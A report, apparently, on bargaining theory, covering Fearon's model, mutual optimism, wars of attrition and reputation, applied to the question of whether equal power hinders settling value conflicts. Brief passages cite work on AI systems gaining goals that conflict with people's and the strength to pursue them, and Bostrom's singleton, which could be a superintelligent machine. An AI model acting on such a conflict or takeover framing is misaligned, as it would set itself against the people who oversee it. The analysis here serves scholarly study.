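# Whether equal capability makes value conflicts between agents harder to settle

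## The question and the bargaining model behind it

When two parties want incompatible things, they can agree on terms, or one can try to get its way by force. Scholars of international politics have long disputed whether agreement comes more easily between equals or between a strong party and a weak one. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) describes a balance-of-power school, which thinks an even distribution of power keeps the peace, and a preponderance-of-power school, which thinks a lopsided one does. Economists study the same problem in strikes and lawsuits, and biologists study it in animals' contests over territory. More recently, it has come up in work on artificial intelligence, because AI systems may come to have goals that conflict with people's and enough strength to pursue them. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies political scientists' main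 model of war to that case.

In this report, parity means that the two parties would have roughly equal chances of prevailing if they fought. Dominance means that one of them would almost certainly prevail. A party with a 70 or 80 percent chance of winning falls between the two: it is the favourite, but it does not dominate. A fight is any costly attempt to impose an outcome, including sabotage and long standoffs as well as wars. A settlement is an outcome that both parties accept rather than fight.

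A value conflict is a dispute in which the parties want different final outcomes, so shared information alone would not end it. If one group wants to flood a valley for electricity and another wants to leave it wild, both may know everything about the valley and still disagree about what to do with it. By contrast, two engineers who disagree about whether a dam will hold can redo the calculation, and one of them will give way. Information still matters in a value conflict, because each side can be wrong about how strong the other is or how much the other cares.

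### What "harder to settle" can mean

In the plainest sense, a dispute is harder to settle when a fight is more likely. Powell calculates the probability that bargaining breaks down in war. People also call a dispute hard when agreement takes a long time, which is a separate matter. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, point out that states often reach agreement peacefully after some offers and counteroffers. A dispute can also be harder because the parties lose more before it ends, whether from fighting or from holding out. By that measure, a ten-year standoff that ends peacefully can be worse than a week of war. Finally, the terms may break down sooner. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, ask why some peace agreements last and others fail. They note that peace can be difficult to maintain even when both former enemies want it, since each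 may see a gain in cheating or fear that the other will cheat first.

How quickly agents reach a settlement and how long it lasts can move in opposite directions. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it against the temptation to cheat. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating is less attractive because the victim can retaliate later. But each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live under them for longer. A long future therefore delays agreement but makes it easier to enforce. So a claim that parity makes conflicts harder to settle could be right if it means that agreements take longer to reach, but wrong if it means that they are less likely to last, and it helps to check which one a writer means.

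None of the four reflects whether the terms are fair. A person who hands a wallet to an armed robber has reached a settlement quickly and without a fight. If dominance does make settlement easier, part of the reason may be that the weaker party gives up nearly everything.

### Fearon's model

Most modern work on the question starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which addresses why rational leaders ever go to war. Fighting harms both sides, so whatever division of territory a war ends in, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Showing that one side expected to gain from a war is therefore not enough to explain it. The explanation also has to identify what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred.

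The model is short. A and B dispute a prize of size 1, say a stretch of territory. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them cA and cB, whoever wins. A's expected result from a fight is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

and B's, by the same reasoning, is 1 − p − cB. These two amounts make up the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get if there is no settlement. A prefers a settlement to a fight when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers one when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or in other words when x is less than p + cB. Any share for A between p − cA and p + cB leaves both better off than fighting, and this set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB. The balance of power, p, has dropped out.

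Suppose each party would lose 0.1 by fighting, a tenth of what the prize is worth, whoever wins. At p = 0.5, A will take anything above 0.4 and B will concede anything below 0.6. At p = 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The stronger party gets more, but the range is still 0.2 wide, so in the basic model parity affects the terms of a settlement but not whether the parties can reach one.

The formula needs a correction when one side is close to outright dominance. At p = 1 it gives a range from 0.9 to 1.1, but A cannot receive more than the whole prize, so the range stops at 1 and is only half as wide. The lower end stays at 0.9 because A would lose 0.1 by fighting, even in victory, and so would accept 0.9 to avoid it. Slantchev (2014) makes the general point in *National Security Strategy*: even a party that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses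 on the winner. The shorter range doesn't mean that settlement has become harder. A fight would still waste 0.2 in all, and B would willingly give up the whole prize to avoid it.

The correction disappears if, as in Goldstein's version, a fight destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes what remains. A then expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so the range for A's share runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. This range is d wide whatever the value of p. (Goldstein gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's share.)

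| Chance that A wins | Range if a fight costs each party 0.1 | Range if a fight destroys 0.2 of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

In Fearon's model, costs are relative to the stake, so cA reflects both the damage A expects and the value A places on winning. If a fight would do 10 units of damage to each side and each values the prize at 100, each side's cost is 0.1. If both cared ten times as much about the prize, the same damage would count for only 0.01, and the bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02. For value conflicts, this may matter more than the balance of power. Opponents who care about little except the point in dispute have almost no room to settle, whether or not they are equally capable.

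The terms within the range depend on the bargaining rules. Suppose A's status quo share, q, is 0.5 and p is 0.8. A expects 0.7 from a fight, so it would rather fight than keep the status quo. In Fearon's simplest bargaining game, A proposes a new division, and B can only accept it or fight. A takes 0.9, the most B will accept. In Powell's model, the two sides alternate offers, and B offers 0.7, just enough that A gains nothing by attacking. Neither set of rules leads to a fight, but the gain from avoiding one goes to A in Fearon's game and to B in Powell's model.

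### The assumptions behind the result

The balance of power makes no difference in this model because of five assumptions. Both parties know p and both costs of fighting, and each can count on the other to keep its promises. The prize can be divided into shares of any size. Both parties are risk-neutral, so they value a sure half of the prize the same as an even chance of winning all of it. The costs of fighting do not depend on the balance of power. Anyone who argues that parity helps or hurts has to drop at least one of these assumptions.

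The assumption that the parties are indifferent to risk is probably the least important. Fearon shows that parties who dislike gambling have a wider range of divisions they both prefer to fighting, and would have such a range even if fighting cost nothing. A party that enjoys gambling could refuse every division, but Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like that, though Hitler may have been.

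The assumption about costs matters more. If a fight between equals drags on and costs each of them 0.2, while a one-sided fight ends quickly and costs each side 0.05, the range is 0.4 wide at parity and 0.1 wide at p = 0.8. Equals have more room to settle because they would lose more by fighting. Powell raises a related possibility, that a state's expected costs fall as it grows stronger, and notes that neither of the two schools bases its argument on anything so subtle.

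Fearon's three explanations of war come from dropping the remaining assumptions. The first is that a party has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. If claiming to be resolute earned B better terms, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning changed few minds in Berlin. To convince an opponent, a party has to do something that a bluffer would hesitate to do, such as mobilising its army, and such steps can themselves bring on the war. Private information can also produce mutual optimism, in which each party rates its own chances higher than its opponent does.

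His next explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both parties would prefer to fighting fails because one of them could not credibly promise to keep it. That party may, for instance, be growing stronger and soon be able to demand more. His last explanation is that some prizes, such as a throne with two claimants, may be impossible to divide. Fearon finds this the least convincing, since opponents can usually add money or some other issue to the bargain, or draw lots.

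Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He argues that even where they hold, explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, no single war can show whether parity is dangerous, and any effect would appear only as a difference in the rate of war across many disputes.

### Capability and the power to prevail

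Two parties can be equally capable without being at parity. Capability is how well a party reasons, plans, builds or persuades. The p in the model is its chance of prevailing in a fight, which depends only partly on skill. For states, Slantchev's list of factors includes the size and quality of their forces, their economies, their ability to finance the fighting, the quality of command, and luck. Two chess players with the same rating are not at parity if one of them starts without a queen. Numbers and access matter too. A brilliant strategist has very little power if opponents control the building, the money and the electricity.

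The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows that general strength can be a poor guide to the odds in a particular fight. Russian leaders thought their military could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked immediately, and Japan went on to win. Fearon recounts that Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and a plan for exploiting them. The chance to move first also helps explain why Japan rated its chances higher than Russia did.

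A first-mover advantage can also prevent a settlement between equals. Suppose two parties have the same skills, each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, and whoever strikes first wins 60 percent of the time. Each can expect 0.5 from a surprise attack, so a peaceful division must give each at least 0.5, which uses up the whole prize. With any larger advantage, no division can keep both from attacking.

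In Fearon's 1998 model of a standoff where nobody attacks, the more powerful state is the one that loses less while there is no agreement. It can hold out longer, whatever the size of its army.

Two agents that are equal overall can also differ greatly in particular skills. Suppose A wins four out of five fights on computer networks and B wins four out of five on the ground. If a conflict is equally likely to happen in either arena, p is 0.5. If A can choose the arena, p is 0.8. Goldstein expects AI systems to have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses compared with humans. For example, biological weapons may not harm them. Goldstein sees no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. AI systems would also need resources and some way of acting together before their abilities amounted to power.

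There are three main positions on how the distribution of power affects settlement. A. F. K. Organski, whom Powell cites for the preponderance school, argued that dominance makes peace more likely, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Arnold Wolfers argued for parity, because he thought a balance of power restrains every side. Powell argues that the distribution of power alone does not determine whether the sides settle, and that the danger comes from a gap between what a side could expect to win by force and what it already holds.

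## The case that a clearly stronger party makes settlement easier

The idea that equality breeds conflict goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes how people would live without a government. Hobbes considers people equal in the sense that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. His earlier *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen* reasons that people who can kill one another, the greatest thing anyone can do to another, "can do equal things". He argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so when two of them want something they cannot both have, neither gives way. Each also has reason to strike first, for fear of what the other may do. Hobbes thinks vanity makes this worse, since nearly everyone believes that few others are as wise as they are, because they see their own wit close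 up and other people's from a distance.

Equality alone would not produce this result in Fearon's model. If each party can easily kill the other, fighting would badly harm both, which widens the bargaining range. Hobbes's argument works only if equals overestimate their chances or nobody is there to make them keep a deal. Later writers developed both ideas.

A. F. K. Organski argues in *World Politics* (1958) that the strong need not fight and the weak dare not, because the weak have no hope of winning. In the bargaining model, this argument holds when B's chance of winning, 1 − p, is smaller than its cost of fighting, cB. B's expected payoff from a fight, 1 − p − cB, is then negative, so B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight for it. If fighting would cost B 0.1, this happens when A's chance of winning passes 90 percent. A can then demand the whole prize and get it. A needs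 only a rough idea of B's strength, because it no longer has to judge how large a demand would make B fight.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey focused on beliefs about strength rather than strength itself. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), quote his thesis that war usually follows a crisis in which the two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Besides counting soldiers, each side has to judge morale, how allies will behave, how long the fighting will last and whether its economy can sustain it. Scholars have used the same idea to argue that wars end once fighting has made the two sides' estimates converge, because they can then agree on terms.

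Blainey's thesis concerns disagreement about relative strength. It implies that two parties who both know they are evenly matched have no reason to fight. The thesis supports dominance only if errors about strength are larger, or do more harm, between equals than between unequal parties.

### How errors about strength prevent a deal

Let pA be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and pB be B's estimate of A's chance. A will accept any share above pA − cA. B will let A have any share below pB + cB. No division satisfies both if

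pA − pB > cA + cB

so a deal is impossible when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the total cost of fighting. The two sides need not both expect to win. If A puts its own chance at 0.3 and B puts A's chance at 0.1, the gap is 0.2, and they have no deal if fighting would cost them less than that in total. Errors in the other direction do no harm: if A is more pessimistic about its chances than B is, the bargaining range gets wider.

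The balance of power affects how much a misjudgement of strength changes the estimated chance of winning. Suppose A's chance of winning, p, equals its share of the two parties' total strength, so that a party twice as strong as its opponent wins two times out of three. If someone overestimates A's strength by a small fraction e, their estimate of p rises by about p(1 − p)e. That is 0.25e when the parties are equal but only 0.09e when A is nine times as strong, so the same misjudgement changes the estimate almost three times as much between equals.

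Suppose each party overrates its own strength by 20 percent but judges its opponent's correctly, and that they would lose a total of 0.06 by fighting. If they are equally strong, each thinks it is 1.2 times as strong as the other.

| True strength, A to B | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Gap | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.091 | No |
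| 2 to 1 | 0.706 | 0.625 | 0.081 | No |
| 4 to 1 | 0.828 | 0.769 | 0.058 | Yes |
| 9 to 1 | 0.915 | 0.882 | 0.033 | Yes |

No deal is possible between equals, but there is plenty of room for one when one party is nine times as strong as the other. A deal becomes possible at a ratio of about 3.8 to 1, so a two-to-one advantage is not enough. The contrast is sharper in fights where a modest edge in strength usually decides the outcome. If the chance of winning depends on the cube of strength, for instance, the gap is 0.27 between equals and less than 0.002 at nine to one.

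The result assumes that the size of the error and the losses from fighting stay fixed. At nine to one, a deal becomes impossible if each party overrates itself by about 40 percent, which could happen if the weaker party is a guerrilla force that hides its numbers. Even the small gap at nine to one is enough to prevent a deal if a one-sided fight is so short and does so little damage that the parties' combined losses are less than 0.033.

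The arithmetic also applies only to mistakes about strength. If A misjudges how much B cares about the outcome, and therefore how much loss B would accept, the error doesn't shrink as A gets stronger. This may be the more common mistake in value conflicts.

### Evidence on uncertainty and on rank

In the example, equals make errors of the same size as anyone else, but Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argues that equals know less about each other. In Reed's model, a simple ultimatum game, a challenger makes a demand without knowing the least that the defender would accept. It therefore sometimes asks for too much and provokes a fight, which it would never do if it knew. Reed combines this model with an empirical analysis of conflict between states and concludes that private information matters most as states approach parity, which makes militarised conflict more likely. On this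 view, the balance of power affects war mainly through what the two sides don't know.

A test like this is difficult because researchers cannot directly observe what a government did not know. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, criticise the usual proxies for uncertainty, including the balance of power and relative capabilities, as imprecise. They also expect the opposite effect, that states on average become more prudent as the outcome of a war becomes harder to predict.

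The two claims concern different kinds of uncertainty. In Reed's, the defender knows something that the challenger does not. Bas and Schub write about the role of chance in war itself. Two states that both know their odds are even have no private information about strength, yet neither can predict who will win. Both kinds of uncertainty may peak at parity. In the example above, p(1 − p) measures how far an error about strength moves the odds, and it is also the variance of a bet that pays 1 with probability p. Parity therefore gives the parties the most room for miscalculation and, if they dislike risk, the most reason for caution, but the formula cannot show which effect is larger.

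Evidence about individuals points towards Reed's side. In *Collision of Wills* (2003), Gould argues that people come to blows over small debts, rude remarks and parking spaces because they are fighting to establish who is superior. He says violence is therefore more common among friends and social equals than when one person clearly outranks the other. According to an article in City Journal, his data from American cities and Indian villages show that people are four to eight times as likely to kill someone of their own status as someone of higher or lower status. Gould extended the idea to groups, drawing partly on his research in Corsica. He argued, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's profile *Roger V. Gould*, that groups turn to violence when a rival's actions cast doubt on their solidarity, and that conflict should increase when an established hierarchy breaks down.

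A ratio between four and eight is large, though part of it could come from who meets whom. People spend much of their time with others of similar status, so they have more chances to quarrel with them. Social rank also differs from fighting strength, which is a larger problem. A landlord outranks a tenant but may well lose a fight with one. Gould's findings therefore support the claim that clear rank prevents violence, which is weaker than the claim that dominance does. His explanation also fits disputes about rank better than other disputes. Settling two neighbours' rank removes the reason for their fight if they are fighting over who is superior, but not if they disagree about whether to flood a valley.

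### A dominant party as enforcer

Hobbes's remedy for equality was a ruler strong enough to keep everyone else to their agreements. Where no such power exists, he argues in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, whoever keeps their side of an agreement first has no assurance that the other party will do the same, because words alone are too weak to hold back ambition and anger. With a sovereign to punish cheats, people can safely make deals they would otherwise have to refuse.

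A stronger party can make settlement easier when striking first is an advantage. Suppose B and C are equally strong and are fighting over a prize worth 1. Whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. Either could expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. Now suppose a much stronger party, A, will take 0.2 from whichever of them attacks first. A surprise attack is then worth only 0.4, so any division that gives each of them at least 0.4 will hold.

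The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the extreme case, which he calls a "singleton". This is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could stop arms races and other contests that leave all competitors worse off. Bostrom does not assume that a singleton would be good, and a bad one would be very hard to remove.

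The *City Journal* article describes a similar order among macaques. Low-ranking animals could mix without fear of attack because they knew that high-ranking ones would step in. When the leaders were gone, the remaining macaques began competing for power and violence broke out. This fits both the enforcement argument and Gould's, since losing the leaders removed the enforcers and also made the ranking uncertain.

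B and C are equals who settle more easily because A, which is stronger than both, can enforce their agreement. This does not show that unequal opponents settle more easily. If A is itself a party to the dispute, nobody can punish A for breaking its word. Hobbes holds that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear is bound to keep it, but the weaker prince has no similar way to make the stronger one keep it.

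### When both sides agree on the odds

Powell's 1996 model shows that parties can fight even when they agree on their relative strength. Both states know the distribution of power, but war is still possible because neither knows how high the other's costs of fighting are.

A small example shows how this affects the case for dominance. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, and A's chance of winning a fight is p = 0.5. A would lose 0.05 by fighting. B would lose 0.02 if it cares intensely about the prize and 0.15 if it does not, and A cannot tell which. A can safely ask for 0.52, which B will concede in either case, or gamble by asking for 0.65, which B will concede only if it does not care intensely. If B does care intensely, they fight, which is worth 0.45 to A. The gamble is worthwhile if A thinks the chance that B does not care intensely is more than 35 percent.

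At p = 0.8 all three amounts are 0.3 higher, but the threshold is still 35 percent, so being the clear favourite has not made A safer to bargain with. The danger begins to fall only above p = 0.85, because A's bolder demand is then already the whole prize and cannot rise further. It disappears at p = 0.98, when even an intensely committed B would give up everything rather than fight. Organski's argument therefore requires outright dominance rather than a mere advantage, and the more the weaker party cares, the more complete that dominance must be. If B's losses from fighting would equal only a thousandth of the prize's value to it, A needs a 99.9 percent chance of winning to remove the danger. Critics of the preponderance school add that a stronger party may demand more.

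### Whether rational parties can both be optimistic

One problem with the arithmetic of mutual optimism is that B's willingness to fight should make A wonder what B knows. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Going by her own die alone, Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4, and Alice's 4 cannot win. Both therefore stop playing with a 4, and the same reasoning then rules out a 5. A 6 can now only tie, and a tie still costs the fee, so nobody plays.

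Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. They assume that either side can avoid war by choosing to settle, and that the terms of the settlement do not depend on how the two behaved in the crisis. They also assume that the sides begin with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Across all the situations in which the two would go to war, their average chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their average shares under a settlement. Since war also has costs, they cannot both do better on average by fighting. Each knows when a war is about to begin, so at least one of them should choose to settle.

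The proof still holds if leaders ignore unwelcome news, but it can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that no evidence accounts for. So in the example of parties who overrate themselves by 20 percent, the reason for their overconfidence matters. A party that has seen favourable secret evidence about its own forces should reconsider when it sees that the other is ready to fight, but it may learn nothing from this if its overconfidence comes from vanity of the kind Hobbes described.

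Slantchev and Tarar reply that a country cannot refuse to be attacked, unlike Alice, who can refuse the bet and lose nothing. In one case they give, which Fey and Ramsay's assumptions allow, each side has an even chance of winning and war would cost each of them a quarter of the prize. War is then worth 0.25 to each, so if a settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second side would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model that side cannot fight, because its opponent can prevent war by choosing to negotiate. So the model rules out war by letting one side impose terms that the other finds worse than fighting.

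In Slantchev and Tarar's account, optimism leads to war through a gamble. Suppose A makes an offer without knowing whether B is strong or weak. A generous offer satisfies B either way, while a low offer saves A something if B is weak and leads to war if B is strong. A makes the low offer when it thinks the probability that B is strong is less than

(ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cA + cB)

where ph is B's chance of winning if it is strong and pw its chance if it is weak. Parity matters here too, because the same doubt about B's forces produces a larger difference between ph and pw when the sides are close. Suppose B's forces are either as large as they look or half as large again, and fighting would cost each side 0.03. If the two look equal, B's chance of winning is 0.5 or 0.6, and A gambles whenever it thinks B is less than 62.5 percent likely to be strong. If A looks nine times as strong, B's chance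 is 0.10 or 0.14, and the threshold falls to about 42 percent. A large advantage makes the gamble less tempting, but A may still take it.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of model. They object that once B rejects the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would want to offer better terms, so war happens only because the rules of the game do not let A make another offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer with a case in which B's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 percent, each equally likely as far as A knows, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A's best first offer is one that only the weakest B would accept. If B refuses, A's best second offer is one that the middle B would accept but the strongest would not, so the strongest B still fights. Slantchev and Tarar add that if A could always prevent war by continuing to talk, it would never have to concede anything.

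Part of the dispute is over what "optimism" means. For Slantchev and Tarar, A is optimistic if it is confident enough that B is weak, and B is optimistic if it really is strong. Under these definitions, war happens in their basic model exactly when both sides are optimistic. For Fey and Ramsay, mutual optimism requires both sides to believe, just before the war starts, that they will win. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) considers models in which either side can start a war, and concludes that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war.

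Slantchev and Tarar's argument is more convincing for most value conflicts, since a party can attack or sabotage its opponent without the opponent's consent. They also point out that a player with a 6 in the dice game would like to hide it so that the other will play, whereas a strong party in a crisis wants its opponent to know that it is strong. The strong party still faces the problem of bluffing that Fearon described.

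Still, a gap between estimates does not make a fight certain. Leventoğlu and Tarar show that the parties can reach a peaceful agreement through offers and counteroffers, even when one has private information, if the dissatisfied side is patient enough. Equals who misjudge each other may therefore settle late rather than go to war.

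## Wars of attrition between equals and between unequals

Settling a dispute late can waste as much as fighting over it. The standard model of such delay, the war of attrition, comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, studied disputes in which two animals display at each other without touching and the first to give up loses. Economists have since used the model to explain strikes, fights over technical standards, and price wars in which each firm hopes the other will close. In the model's simplest version, long standoffs happen even though both sides know what the prize is worth and how much they lose by waiting.

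### A standoff between equals

Two parties want a prize worth V to each. Both lose c per unit of time until one quits, and the other then takes the prize. Each party decides only how long to hold out.

Maynard Smith showed that stable behaviour in a war of attrition has to be unpredictable. No fixed time for holding out can be right for everybody. If everyone held out for exactly four days, a party that stayed slightly longer would win every time. And if the losses from four days exceeded half the prize's value, two parties with even chances would lose on average and would do better to quit at once.

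The rate of quitting follows from a short calculation. Suppose B quits at rate λ, so that in a short time dt it quits with probability λdt. By staying for that time, A pays c dt and wins V with probability λdt. If the gain were larger than the cost, A would never leave, and if it were smaller, A would leave immediately. A is willing to do either only when

λV = c, or λ = c/V

The same reasoning gives A's quitting rate. The two parties' rates add up to 2c/V, so the standoff lasts V/(2c) on average. Each party loses c per unit of time, or V/2 on average over the whole standoff, so their combined average loss equals V, the full value of the prize.

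With V = 10 and c = 1 per day, the average standoff lasts five days, and each side loses 5 by waiting. Each side wins half the time, so its expected winnings are also 5 and its average net gain is zero. The length varies widely, with about one standoff in twenty lasting more than fifteen days. Halving c doubles the average length, so each side still loses 5 on average by waiting.

Maynard Smith points out that V measures only the difference between winning and losing. An animal that loses a meal can look for another, so V is the effort of finding it, and the model doesn't imply that animals would spend as much energy fighting over food as the food contains. In a value conflict, V is the difference between getting one's own way and living with the other side's, which may be much smaller than the importance of the subject.

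Talking does not help either, because anyone could announce that they will hold out forever. Such an announcement would carry no information, much like the bluffing Fearon described. Maynard Smith cites observations of Siamese fighting fish whose displays varied widely in length. The eventual winner and loser did not differ consistently until close to the end.

Maynard Smith remarks that rational equals would toss a coin, and each would then expect 5 rather than nothing. Animals can get the same benefit from any difference that both can see, even one with no bearing on strength. Suppose the first to arrive always holds out and latecomers always leave. A latecomer gains nothing by staying, because the first arrival will outlast it, and the first arrival has no reason to give way. In an experiment with hamadryas baboons, a male that had watched another male pair with a female did not challenge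 him for her. When the experimenter reversed the roles with a different female, the other male held back. The two males did not need to find out which was stronger. Equal strength leads to a wasteful standoff only if the parties have no such convention, and in a value conflict each side may reject any convention that favours the other.

### When one party has more at stake

Now suppose the prize is worth 10 to A and 5 to B, and each still loses 1 per day by waiting. Only the ratio of value to daily loss matters here, so the example would be equivalent if B valued the prize at 10 and lost 2 per day, perhaps because it had fewer resources. A is stronger in the sense that it can wait longer before its losses exceed the prize's value. Fearon's model takes the chance of winning as given, but here we have to work it out.

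A must quit at a rate of 1/5 per day for B to be willing to stay, because B values the prize at only 5. B must quit at a rate of 1/10 per day for A to be willing to stay. A therefore quits twice as fast as B and gives up first two times in three, even though it values the prize twice as much. The standoff lasts 3.3 days on average, and again neither side gains anything overall.

This happens because each party's quitting rate depends on the other's stake. B has less to win, so it needs a better chance of winning to make waiting worthwhile. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky", and it is hard to believe that real disputes work this way. A is indifferent between staying and leaving at every moment, so it has no reason to quit at exactly the rate that keeps B indifferent too.

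The model also has equilibria without any delay. If A will never quit, B should leave immediately, so A never has to carry out its threat. In another equilibrium, B threatens to stay forever and A gives up a prize worth 10. There are many other equilibria between these two extremes. One party may quit at the outset with any probability from zero to one, and if it stays, both then quit at the steady rates already calculated. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) gives a general analysis of these equilibria. The model in this form is therefore compatible with surrender by either side or with a long standoff, whether or not the parties are equal.

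### A small chance that a party never quits

Economists usually remove this ambiguity by assuming that each party might be someone who will never quit. Such a party can be rational. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), each of two firms knows its own costs but not its rival's, and the longer the rival survives, the lower its costs are likely to be. Some firms may have costs so low that they can profit even with a competitor, so they have no reason to leave.

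Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, apply the idea to bargainers, some of whom always insist on a fixed share. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be one of them. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this in the laboratory and found that people imitated the obstinate players the experimenters had introduced.

Suppose A and B are each obstinate with probability z = 0.01. The longer a party stays, the more likely it is to be obstinate, because an ordinary party would probably have quit by then. If a party quits at rate λ per day, this probability grows to z × e^(λt) after t days. A's rate is 0.2, so if A is still there after 23 days, it is certain to be obstinate. B's rate is 0.1, so B would have to stay 46 days before the same was true of it.

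These times cannot differ in equilibrium. If B became certain on day 23 that A would never quit, an ordinary B would give up that day. An ordinary A would anticipate this and not quit on day 22, so its quitting rate would no longer be 0.2. Both reputations must therefore reach certainty on the same day, which requires B to start with a stronger reputation. B's probability of being obstinate grows tenfold over 23 days, so it has to start at 10 percent instead of 1 percent. It rises to 10 percent because an ordinary B usually gives up at the very beginning. If B gives in at once with probability 0.9, a B that remains has a one in ten chance of being obstinate.

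The same calculation gives a general formula. The weaker party concedes immediately with probability

1 − z^(1 − V2/V1)

where V1 is the value of the prize to the stronger party and V2 its value to the weaker one. A's higher quitting rate, which made it lose in the earlier equilibrium, now works in its favour. Since an ordinary A would leave quickly, an A that stays soon looks obstinate.

| Value of the prize to B, if it is worth 10 to A | Chance that B gives in at once, z = 0.1 | z = 0.01 | z = 0.000001 |
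|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Neither party concedes at the start if the two are exactly equal, however small z is. But if they differ at all, the chance of an immediate concession rises towards certainty as z shrinks. When obstinacy is rare, a reputation for it takes longer to build, so a small difference in how fast the two reputations grow has more time to compound.

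For z = 0.01, the chance that a standoff lasts more than five days is 37 percent between equals, 22 percent when the prize is worth 9 to B, and 2 percent when it is worth 5. This is probably the clearest theoretical support for the claim that parity makes conflicts harder to settle, if "harder" means slower and more wasteful. It also suggests that the parity has to be close. If one party has 10 percent more at stake, a gap small enough that most observers would call the two evenly matched, more than a third of their disputes end immediately when z is 0.01, and three quarters do when z is one in a million.

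The probability z that a side is obstinate may well be higher in value conflicts than in disputes over money, because some people would never give up a religious or moral principle. At z = 0.1, B holds out about a third of the time even though A values the prize twice as much. At that z, both sides are obstinate in one dispute in a hundred, and those standoffs never end, whatever the balance between the sides.

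The parties can also differ in how stubborn they look. Suppose A still has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate but B has a 10 percent chance. B's reputation now reaches certainty after 23 days, the same as A's, and neither gives in at the start, even though B has only half as much at stake. If B's chance is 20 percent, A concedes immediately with probability 0.75. Long standoffs therefore come from equality in perceived staying power, which combines stakes, costs and reputation. A zealot with few resources can match a rich opponent who cares less, and either gains by looking unable to back down.

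### When strength is private

In the examples so far, A and B each know how much the other values the prize, but in most value conflicts they do not. Suppose each knows only its own valuation, and an outsider would have the same expectations about both. In the symmetric equilibrium, the party that cares more holds out longer and wins, after a delay that depends on how much the other cares. But Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found that the model also has a continuous range of equilibria in which the two behave differently.

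Myatt models a war of attrition between parties that differ in perceived strength, which is what others believe about a party's valuation of the prize before the standoff begins. He uses three devices to select a single equilibrium: a small chance that a party cannot quit, a small penalty on the winner for having planned to stay longer, and a distant deadline. As each of these becomes negligible, the party that looks weaker gives up immediately, even if it values the prize more.

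The explanation is that a threat to hold out for a very long time is believable only if the party making it might care enough to carry it out. If A is somewhat more likely than B to care a great deal, it may be many times more likely to care enormously, and the longest threats depend on that possibility. The published version, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), adds that uncertainty about a party tends to make it stronger. If two parties seem to care equally on average but one is harder to read, that one is more likely to care enormously. Uncertainty about strength led to fights in the previous section, but here it can prevent a standoff by giving one side an advantage.

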